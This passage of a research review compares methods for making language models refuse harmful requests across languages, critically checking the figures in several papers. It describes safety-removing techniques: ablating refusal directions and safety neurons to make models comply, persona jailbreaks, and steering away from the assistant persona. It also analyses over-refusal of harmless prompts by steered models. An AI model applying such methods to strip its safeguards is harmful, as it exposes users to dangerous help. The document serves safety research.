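The table shows the effect of a clamp with α = 4 on the earlier two-dimensional example, where v is (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows the effect of adding 3v instead.

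| Activation | Score before | Amount added by the clamp | Score after the clamp | Score after adding 3v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| The prompt | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless mean | −0.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The clamp leaves an activation unchanged if it already scores at least α, so it alters the activations of clearly harmful prompts less than addition does. But it pushes harmless prompts hardest, and it gives every activation that started below α the same score. If α is above all the scores, harmful and harmless prompts become indistinguishable along v, and any selectivity has to come from the rest of the activation. Unlike CAST, AdaSteer and the calibrated classifier of Aziz and colleagues, the clamp doesn't check whether a prompt looks harmful before pushing it towards refusal.

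### Gains and false refusals

Faruna tested four models on 100 harmful prompts per language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones. The best balance was in Mistral 7B on Igala, where steering raised refusal of harmful prompts by 75 percentage points and the steered model refused 6% of harmless prompts. The paper doesn't give Mistral's refusal rate before steering, but a 75-point rise means the steered model refused at least 75% of harmful prompts, so its selectivity was at least 69 points. In Yoruba, steering raised the same model's refusal of harmful prompts by 25 points, and the steered model refused 8% of harmless ones.

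In Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmful prompts reportedly rose by 62 to 82 points in the five African languages, but the steered model also refused 96% to 100% of harmless prompts in all six languages, so its selectivity was at most 4 points. For Igala, this over-refusal occurred at the lowest strength tested, so a weaker clamp might have worked better.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are the most complete. This table shows refusal rates in per cent at the highest strength tested, and the selectivity calculated from those rates.

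| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Selectivity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The abstract claims that refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 8% in Mistral and Qwen, but these figures for Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Igbo contradict that. Qwen refused harmful and harmless Hausa prompts at nearly the same rate, although Hausa would look like the greatest success if judged by harmful prompts alone.

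The Hausa result fits what Oppong and colleagues found in the same model, where the average gap between harmful and harmless Hausa prompts along the English direction was close to zero. A direction can cause refusals in a language even if it doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The comparison is loose because Oppong and colleagues measured layer 16, while the table in Faruna's paper is labelled layer 26.

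Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, at 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. Faruna didn't measure its refusals of harmless prompts, and inferred that steering hadn't harmed the model from "near-zero" Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. But the paper lists divergences of 3.53 for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala, both above its own limit of 2.5, so the model may have refused many harmless prompts too.

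Some of the refusals may also have little to do with safety. Faruna had one person check 128 replies. In the 7B and 8B models, most of the replies counted as refusals were deflections that expressed uncertainty about the language, so the paper calls the gains in these models upper bounds. That includes the Igala result in Mistral. In the 70B model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine.

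### Figures that cannot all be right

Several of the gains listed for Llama 3 8B would raise its refusal rate above 100%, which is impossible. Igbo starts at 30% and gains 80 points, for a total of 110%. The totals are 111% for Arabic, 108% for Swahili and 104% for Hausa. The baselines and gains may come from different runs, but the paper doesn't say so. These gains are therefore unreliable, but the finding that the model refused almost all harmless prompts doesn't depend on them.

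The paper also reports that accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, never fell by more than 0.35 percentage points at an effective steering strength. But its table shows a fall of 0.98 points for Mistral, from 60.35% to 59.37%. That measurement used α = 2, whereas the gain in Igala came at α = 25, so the effect of α = 25 on MMLU accuracy is unknown.

A small drop in MMLU accuracy doesn't rule out serious damage. Llama 3 8B lost only 0.28 points at a steering strength that made it refuse every harmless Igala prompt. Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model can rank the letters correctly even if it would refuse the question in ordinary use.

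### Steering with one sparse-autoencoder feature

To avoid these false refusals in Llama 3 8B, Faruna replaced the difference-in-means direction v in the clamp with the dictionary vector of a single sparse autoencoder feature. This feature was strongly active on harmful English prompts and inactive on harmless ones. A single feature might leave out differences in style or topic that an average over prompts picks up. Faruna also reports that the feature raised the probability of refusal words in more than one language, including the Yoruba for "cannot".

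Refusal of harmful prompts rose by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba. Faruna attributes the small Yoruba gain to a ceiling effect, because the unsteered model refused only 14% of prompts. But a low starting rate leaves more room for improvement, and Igala gained much more from a similar starting rate of 16%.

The paper concludes that the feature removes the false refusals, though it didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts for this method. It argues that a KL divergence below 1 on harmless prompts rules out widespread refusal of them. But Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa prompts at a divergence of 0.49. The feature's divergences in Igbo and Igala were 2.35 and 1.35, so those results don't meet the paper's threshold anyway.

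At a higher strength, the reported gain in Igala was 84.4 points, or 76 of the 90 prompts. The baseline of 16% is about 14 prompts, so the steered model apparently refused all 90. The figures for Igbo also add up to 100%, so the model may simply have been refusing everything.

### Whether Arabic is an exception

Faruna claims that the English direction fails in Arabic on every model and at every strength, and attributes this to a mismatch between the two languages' activations. Steering reduced Arabic refusals by 20 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by up to 10 points in Qwen. But the paper gives no Arabic figure for Mistral, and for Llama 3 8B it reports a gain of 21 points with the difference-in-means direction. A gain isn't evidence of failure, and this one is impossible because the stated baseline is 90%.

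Arabic doesn't stand out on the paper's measure of mismatch either. The measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average harmful activations in English and in the other language. Arabic scores 0.90, while Yoruba and Swahili, where steering raised refusals, both score 0.95. Like the clusters that Oppong and colleagues plotted, the measure also reflects differences between the languages that are unrelated to harm.

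The removal experiments by Wang and colleagues are strong evidence that the English direction affects refusal in Arabic. Their unsteered Qwen2.5 7B refused about 84% of harmful Arabic prompts, compared with 11% in Faruna's test. Different prompts may explain part of this gap. Faruna's test could also have missed refusals written in Arabic, but Faruna doesn't explain how the study flagged refusals. Faruna's results show that this clamp did badly in Arabic at the strengths tested in two models, but not that English directions always fail there.

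### Amplifying neurons and editing weights

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, worked with individual neurons instead of a direction. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes internally before it updates the residual stream. They looked for "safety neurons", whose values differed markedly between harmful and harmless prompts, and multiplied the values of the English safety neurons by a factor above 1. Harmful replies became less common in several languages, but the size of the reduction varied widely between them.

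Liang and colleagues attribute the variation to how many safety neurons each language shares with English. The overlap was fairly high for high-resource languages and lower for low-resource ones. Multiplication can't activate a neuron that is nearly inactive. If a neuron has a value of 2 on a harmful English prompt and 0.1 on its Bengali translation, doubling gives 4 and 0.2. Adding a direction avoids this limitation because the added amount doesn't depend on the starting value.

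They then changed the weights that feed the safety neurons, so that harmful prompts in other languages would produce values closer to the English ones. The edit ΔW minimises the sum of three terms:

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harmful contains the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in the other languages, and D is the gap between the neurons' current values and the English target. The first term is small when the edit closes that gap, the second when it barely affects harmless prompts, and the third when the edit itself is small. The constants γ and λ weight the last two terms. Liang and colleagues also restricted the edit to a limited number of independent patterns because they had few examples. One matrix calculation then gives the best edit, without gradual training.

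They tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts, machine-translated from English into seven languages. The table shows how many replies a classifier flagged as unsafe before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
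| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the edit eliminated about 80% of the unsafe replies in English but only 39% in Bengali, which had the most unsafe replies before the edit. In both Llama models, results for Hebrew got slightly worse. The method also needs translated prompts in the target languages, so it isn't a pure transfer from English. Liang and colleagues call the test "zero-shot" in the sense that the edit had not used the test prompts.

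MPO is a training method meant to make a model prefer safe replies as strongly in other languages as in English. In Bengali, MPO did better than the edit in Qwen2.5 7B, with 25 unsafe replies compared with 60, but worse in Llama 3.2 3B, with 91 compared with 65. Combining the two methods gave the lowest Bengali count in both models.

Accuracy mostly stayed close to its original level on two multilingual tests, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. The largest relative loss was in Qwen2 0.5B, whose mathematics score fell from 7.75% to 5.27%. However, Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the edited models refused harmless requests more often. Their second term is meant to prevent this, but it only covers prompts that resemble the harmless examples used to compute the edit.

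### Preference training in twelve European languages

An alternative to steering is to train the model on English refusals. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees two replies to the same question and its weights change to favour the preferred one. The paper's dataset, RefusEU, pairs each harmful question with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the refusal is always preferred.

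The researchers started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which others had removed a refusal direction. These models often gave harmful replies in all twelve languages. The average rate was 59% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger one, compared with 10% and 3% for the ordinary versions. The table gives the percentage of harmful test questions that received a harmful reply after different kinds of training. The researchers class six of the languages, from Polish to Latvian, as low-resource, although all six are far better resourced than Igala.

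| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direction removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

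Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, it still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. But in the 8B model, English-only training gave a lower average rate of harmful replies (2.5%) than training on all twelve languages (3.5%).

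Even in the 70B model, English-only training removed more than 90% of the harmful replies on average. The remaining gap may also come partly from the amount of data, because the twelve-language set had twelve times as many pairs. A fairer test would spread 2,889 pairs over the twelve languages.

These results are harder to generalise because the starting models had once been able to refuse in these languages. Training may have restored that ability faster than it could create it in a language where the model had never refused reliably. All the preferred replies were also refusals, so we can't tell from the low rates of harmful replies whether the models learned to recognise harm or just to refuse more.

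In separate runs that each trained the 8B model in a single language, training transferred best from English and French and worst from Latvian and Lithuanian. Ivanova found a similar ranking for steering directions. Directions from languages with less support in the model worked less well in other languages.

### Pathways shared with English

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched models for the parts that such training would need to strengthen. They found safety neurons in each language, then linked neurons in adjacent layers into "pathways". They linked two neurons if both tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. A language's shared pathways are those it has in common with English.

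Replacing the values of the neurons in these pathways with their averages on harmless prompts made the models less likely to refuse. The rate of harmful replies to AdvBench prompts in other languages rose from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The same change to random pathways in Qwen3 8B left the rate at 32.3%. This is causal evidence that refusals in different languages depend partly on the same neurons.

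Disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen raised the rate to only 82.7%, less than disabling the shared ones alone did. Perhaps the larger intervention damaged the model enough that some replies were no longer useful to an attacker.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights associated with the English pathways, less than 1% of each model. They compared training on English data alone with training on a mix of English and other languages. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, English data alone reduced Gemma 2 9B's average rate of harmful replies from 12.3% to 3.9%, and the mixed data reduced it to 2.3%. Qwen3 8B's rate was 23.4% with English data alone and 8.3% with mixed data.

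The paper reports Qwen's original rate as 15.2% on MultiJail and 22.8% on AdvBench, but its other results suggest that these two figures may be swapped. Either way, English-only training didn't improve the MultiJail result.

Safety training can reduce harmful replies in a language even without examples in that language. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma on several languages, leaving out a different one in each of five runs. On MultiJail, the average rate of harmful replies in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

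They also checked for false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The refusal rate fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest is in English and the paper doesn't mention translating it, so these results are weak evidence about false refusals in Bengali or Swahili.

### Why a direction can transfer when training does not

Steering adds the refusal signal directly to the activations, so it works if the later layers turn that signal into a refusal in the target language. Training has to teach the model to produce the signal in response to harmful prompts, and what the model learns from English prompts may not apply to prompts in other languages.

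*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives some evidence that the later step is shared across languages. It shifted a Spanish refusal towards English in a Llama model, and the reply changed language but remained a refusal. The language of a reply can therefore vary separately from whether the model refuses, at least between two high-resource languages.

A small example shows how this can make steering transfer better than training. Suppose a model refuses when a signal r reaches 1, where

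r = w₁ × harm + w₂ × English

The first feature responds to harm in any language, although more weakly in Bengali, and the second is present only in English prompts. Both weights start at 0. A harmful English prompt has the values (1, 1), a harmful Bengali one (0.4, 0) and a harmless Bengali one (0, 0). Training only on harmful English prompts raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5 and r reaches 1 for those prompts. For the harmful Bengali prompt, r is then only 0.2, so the model still answers it.

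Steering that adds 1 to r makes the untrained model refuse both the harmful and the harmless Bengali prompts. Training on Bengali examples as well could raise w₁ to 2.5, which would bring the harmful Bengali prompt to 1 while the harmless one stayed at 0. Steering transfers more easily in this example because it doesn't depend on recognising harm, which is also why it causes false refusals.

Miao and colleagues describe the condition for training to transfer in terms of gradients, the changes to the weights that would raise a model's error fastest. After a small training step of size η on English data, the error in another language changes by approximately

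−η × (gradient in English · gradient in the other language)

If the English gradient is (1, 2) and the other language's gradient is (2, 1), their dot product is 4, so a training step on English also reduces the error in the other language. If the other language's gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 0 and the English step has no effect on that error. If the dot product is negative, the step increases the error. Shared neurons are therefore not enough for English training to help another language. Training in the two languages must also push the shared weights in compatible directions. Adding examples in the other language helps because the training then includes that language's own gradient, which always has a positive dot product with itself.

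English-only training transferred well in most of the RefusEU tests, while steering gave Qwen hardly any selectivity in Hausa or Swahili. This contrast should be read cautiously, because none of these studies compares the two methods on the same model, languages and harmless prompts. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach between the two. It adds a term to ordinary safety training that rewards the model when its activations for the same prompt in different languages point in similar directions, so that what it learns in one language is more likely to apply in the others.

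## An English direction compared with one from the user's own language

Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions worked less well than the English one, even on Bashkir and Tajik prompts. But Qwen rarely refuses in those languages, and Aziz and colleagues found that directions learned from a few low-resource examples usually did worse. A fairer comparison needs a direction that doesn't depend on refusals. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed one such direction, the assistant axis, separately in 31 languages and tested steering in nine. The axis from the user's own language was slightly more effective than the English one.

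### What the assistant axis measures

A chat model answers as a helpful AI assistant by default, but it can also play a pirate or a hacker if a prompt tells it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer the same questions in their default character and in up to 275 roles. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies and took a difference in means:

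assistant axis = μ_default − μ_role-play

The higher the score, the more the model's activations resemble those of its default character rather than those of other characters.

Refusal and harmfulness directions come from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, while the assistant axis comes from contrasting characters answering the same questions. The assistant axis can therefore exist even in a language where the model never refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that the assistant axis was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B.

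Steering along it also has a different effect. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant made harmful replies much less common, but refusals rose only slightly in some models. The model usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

However, directions at nearly right angles can still interact. Zhong and Li steered Llama towards a compliant persona, along a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.180. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, though more than half of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. Removing the persona direction in a later layer brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. A model's persona can therefore affect whether it refuses.

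### An axis for each language

Yoo and colleagues worked with Qwen3-32B. They chose 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions that Lu and colleagues had used, and GPT-5.6 Sol translated them into 30 languages. GPT-4.1-mini rated how fully Qwen played the role in each reply from 0 to 3, and only replies rated 3 counted towards the role-play average. The default average came from Qwen's replies to the same questions without a role.

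The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The table groups the 30 languages by their share of Common Crawl, using the same cut-offs as Aziz and colleagues.

| Languages | Mean cosine with English | Replies fully in role |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| Medium-resource | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Low-resource | 0.577 | 37.9% |

The model stayed in role less often in low-resource languages, so the axes for those languages came from fewer replies and might just be noisier. Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the replies, whatever their rating, and the correlation between web share and similarity to English was still 0.774. They also built the Swahili axis twice, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.886, compared with 0.969 for two English versions. If Swahili and English differed only by random error, the expected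 cosine between them would be about √(0.886 × 0.969), or 0.93, but the observed cosine was 0.378.

No native speakers checked the translations, and repeated runs can't reveal a bad translation or any other error that occurs in every run. Tokenization also matters. Languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits into more tokens per character had axes less similar to the English one, even after Yoo and colleagues controlled for each language's share of the web.

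Chinese is an exception. It is a high-resource language and Qwen's developer is Chinese, but the Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31 before scaling, so the default assistant and the other characters are unusually far apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, related to how Qwen models handle politically sensitive topics, but did not test this.

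### Steering with either axis

The steering test used 315 harmful requests from MultiJail in each of nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A translated jailbreak before each request told the model to play an amoral character. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 meant clear and useful help with the request. Yoo and colleagues call the share of replies rated 3 the harmful assistance rate.

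Without steering, the rate was 0.511. Steering towards the assistant at the strongest setting lowered it to 0.229, and steering away from the assistant raised it to 0.577. The starting rate is so high because of the jailbreak, so it doesn't describe how Qwen normally answers harmful requests in these languages.

Both axes worked in both directions, and the own-language axis had the larger effect:

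| Steering | Advantage of the own-language axis | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the assistant, average over strengths | 2.1 points more harmful assistance | Yes (p = 0.000023) |
| Towards the assistant, weakest setting | 1.8 points less | Yes |
| Towards the assistant, strong steering | Similar reduction with either axis | No (p = 0.082) |

The first p-value means that, if the two axes were equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur about twice in 100,000 repetitions. It doesn't measure the size of the difference. With 2,835 requests at each strength, 2.1 points is about 60 replies.

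Such a small difference can be statistically significant because both directions are tested on the same requests. Suppose they lead to the same outcome on 2,675 requests and to different outcomes on the other 160. If neither direction were better, each would do better on about 80 of the 160, with a standard deviation of about 6. A split of 110 to 50 would be very unlikely by chance, even though the overall difference would be only 60 replies out of 2,835.

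For someone trying to make a model safer, the choice of axis matters little compared with the 28-point drop from steering towards the assistant. An own-language axis adds about 2 points at the weakest setting, and steering slightly harder along the English axis could probably make up the difference. It also requires translated roles and a reliable judge in every language, and so small a gain may not justify that work. The choice matters relatively more when steering away from the assistant, where harmful assistance rose by only 6.6 points at the reported setting.

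When steering towards the assistant, the own-language axis gave a lower harmful assistance rate than the English axis at every strength. This suggests a small advantage, which may hold even under strong steering, where the difference was not significant. The average over nine languages could hide a larger advantage in Swahili, where the two axes differ most. None of the unsteered Chinese replies received a 3, so Chinese adds nothing to the comparison towards the assistant at any strength that only lowers the rate.

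### Why different axes can have similar effects

The English and Swahili axes have a cosine of 0.378, so a push of 10 along the English axis moves an activation only 3.78 along the Swahili one. If the Swahili axis alone controlled the model's character in Swahili, the English axis should work much less well there. But the two axes may share the part that affects harmful assistance and differ mostly in parts that don't.

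Suppose the English axis is (0.8, 0.6) and the other language's axis is (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so they look quite different. But if only the first coordinate affects harmful assistance, steering by the same amount along either axis changes it equally. This is one possible reading of the results, and it would also help explain how the English refusal direction could work in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it.

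Similarity between languages may still matter for steering outside safety. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a steering vector transferred less well between languages whose representations were further apart.

Like many of the refusal experiments, the test included no harmless requests. A reply rated below 3 could be a refusal, a harmless answer, partial help or garbled text, so the lower rate doesn't show how useful the steered model remained.

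### A threshold that fits only English

An English direction can work in another language even if an English threshold doesn't. Lu and colleagues also proposed activation capping, which works like Faruna's clamp but sets a minimum score along the assistant axis. Capping is meant to have no effect while the model behaves as the normal assistant. In English, it cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

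Yoo and colleagues scored each language's default replies along the English axis. The English average was above the English minimum, but the averages for the 30 other languages were below it, generally by more in lower-resource languages. An English cap would therefore push a typical Swahili reply towards the English assistant even if nothing was wrong with it. Aziz and colleagues had found a similar downward shift in harmfulness scores.

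Yoo and colleagues suggest that a lower default score leaves the model closer to role-playing and so easier to jailbreak. But the score could also be lower because the language shifts every activation, including those for role-play, which would leave the distance between the default and role-play characters unchanged. To check this, they measured how far the model moved along the axis when the jailbreak succeeded. Relative to the typical size of an activation, the distance was 0.080 in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones. The shorter distance in low-resource languages fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only two high-resource and three low-resource languages, and the confidence intervals overlap.

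The link between web share and the geometry of the axis also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Yoo and colleagues tested steering only in Qwen.

### English and Chinese in a masked diffusion model

All the models so far are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. At each step, every token can receive information from tokens on both sides.

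In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of Arditi and colleagues to look for a refusal direction in LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model trained mainly on English, Chinese and code. Even the template markers before the request supplied an effective direction, because information flows both ways in this model and earlier tokens can carry information about later ones. This would not work in an autoregressive model.

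They then removed a direction learned in one language while the model answered 100 harmful prompts in the other. They scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases and Llama Guard 2, as Arditi and colleagues had.

| Source → target | Refused, before → after | Rated safe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English → Chinese | 97% → 1% | 99% → 31% |
| Chinese → English | 86% → 3% | 100% → 9% |

The "before" figures for the two languages may be swapped, because elsewhere the paper gives 97% and 99% for English prompts. The list of refusal phrases is entirely in English, so the count could miss refusals written in Chinese. Neither problem is large enough to explain the fall in safety ratings.

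On English prompts, removing the English direction left 0% of replies refused and 16% rated safe, while removing the Chinese direction left 3% refused and 9% rated safe. The Chinese direction was therefore about as effective as the English one. This extends the findings of Wang and colleagues to a different kind of model, but it is not evidence about low-resource languages, because English and Chinese are both major languages in LLaDA's training data.

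### From one model to another

Shnaidman and colleagues also used LLaDA's direction in Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model, and found no measurable change in refusals or safety ratings. They concluded that safety representations depend on the model's architecture. But a direction would probably also fail to transfer between two separately trained autoregressive models, because they don't share a coordinate system either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give this as the reason one model's direction can't be used directly in another.

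Suppose a second model represents everything as the first does but stores each activation (a, b) as (b, −a). The first model's refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.8, −0.6) in the second. The two are at right angles, so steering the second model with the original direction would have no effect on refusal unless the direction were first converted.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used linear maps to convert refusal directions between 11 autoregressive models from five families. They fitted each map to two models' activations on the same prompts, then added the converted direction while the second model answered harmless requests. With a map fitted only to ordinary questions, the converted direction produced on average 54% as much extra refusal as the second model's own direction. Control directions produced at most 1%.

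Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data for the map raised the figure from 54% to 102%. The 54% is better evidence that the models already represent refusal in corresponding ways, because a map fitted to both kinds of prompt can learn the difference between them in the second model. Armstrong and colleagues found that the same 32 prompts were enough to build a direction in the second model from scratch, with 97% of the full effect.

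Conversion may work less well for steering than for detection. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment among three models. The converted detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs.

Wang and colleagues' claim that the refusal direction is universal applies to languages within one model. Prompts in German and Thai pass through the same layers, so a direction learned from one language is already in the coordinates those layers use for the other. A direction taken from a different model has to be converted to the new model's coordinates, and neither study of conversion included a diffusion model such as LLaDA. It is therefore unclear whether LLaDA's direction failed to transfer to Llama 3 because the two models represent refusal differently or only because they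 use different coordinates.
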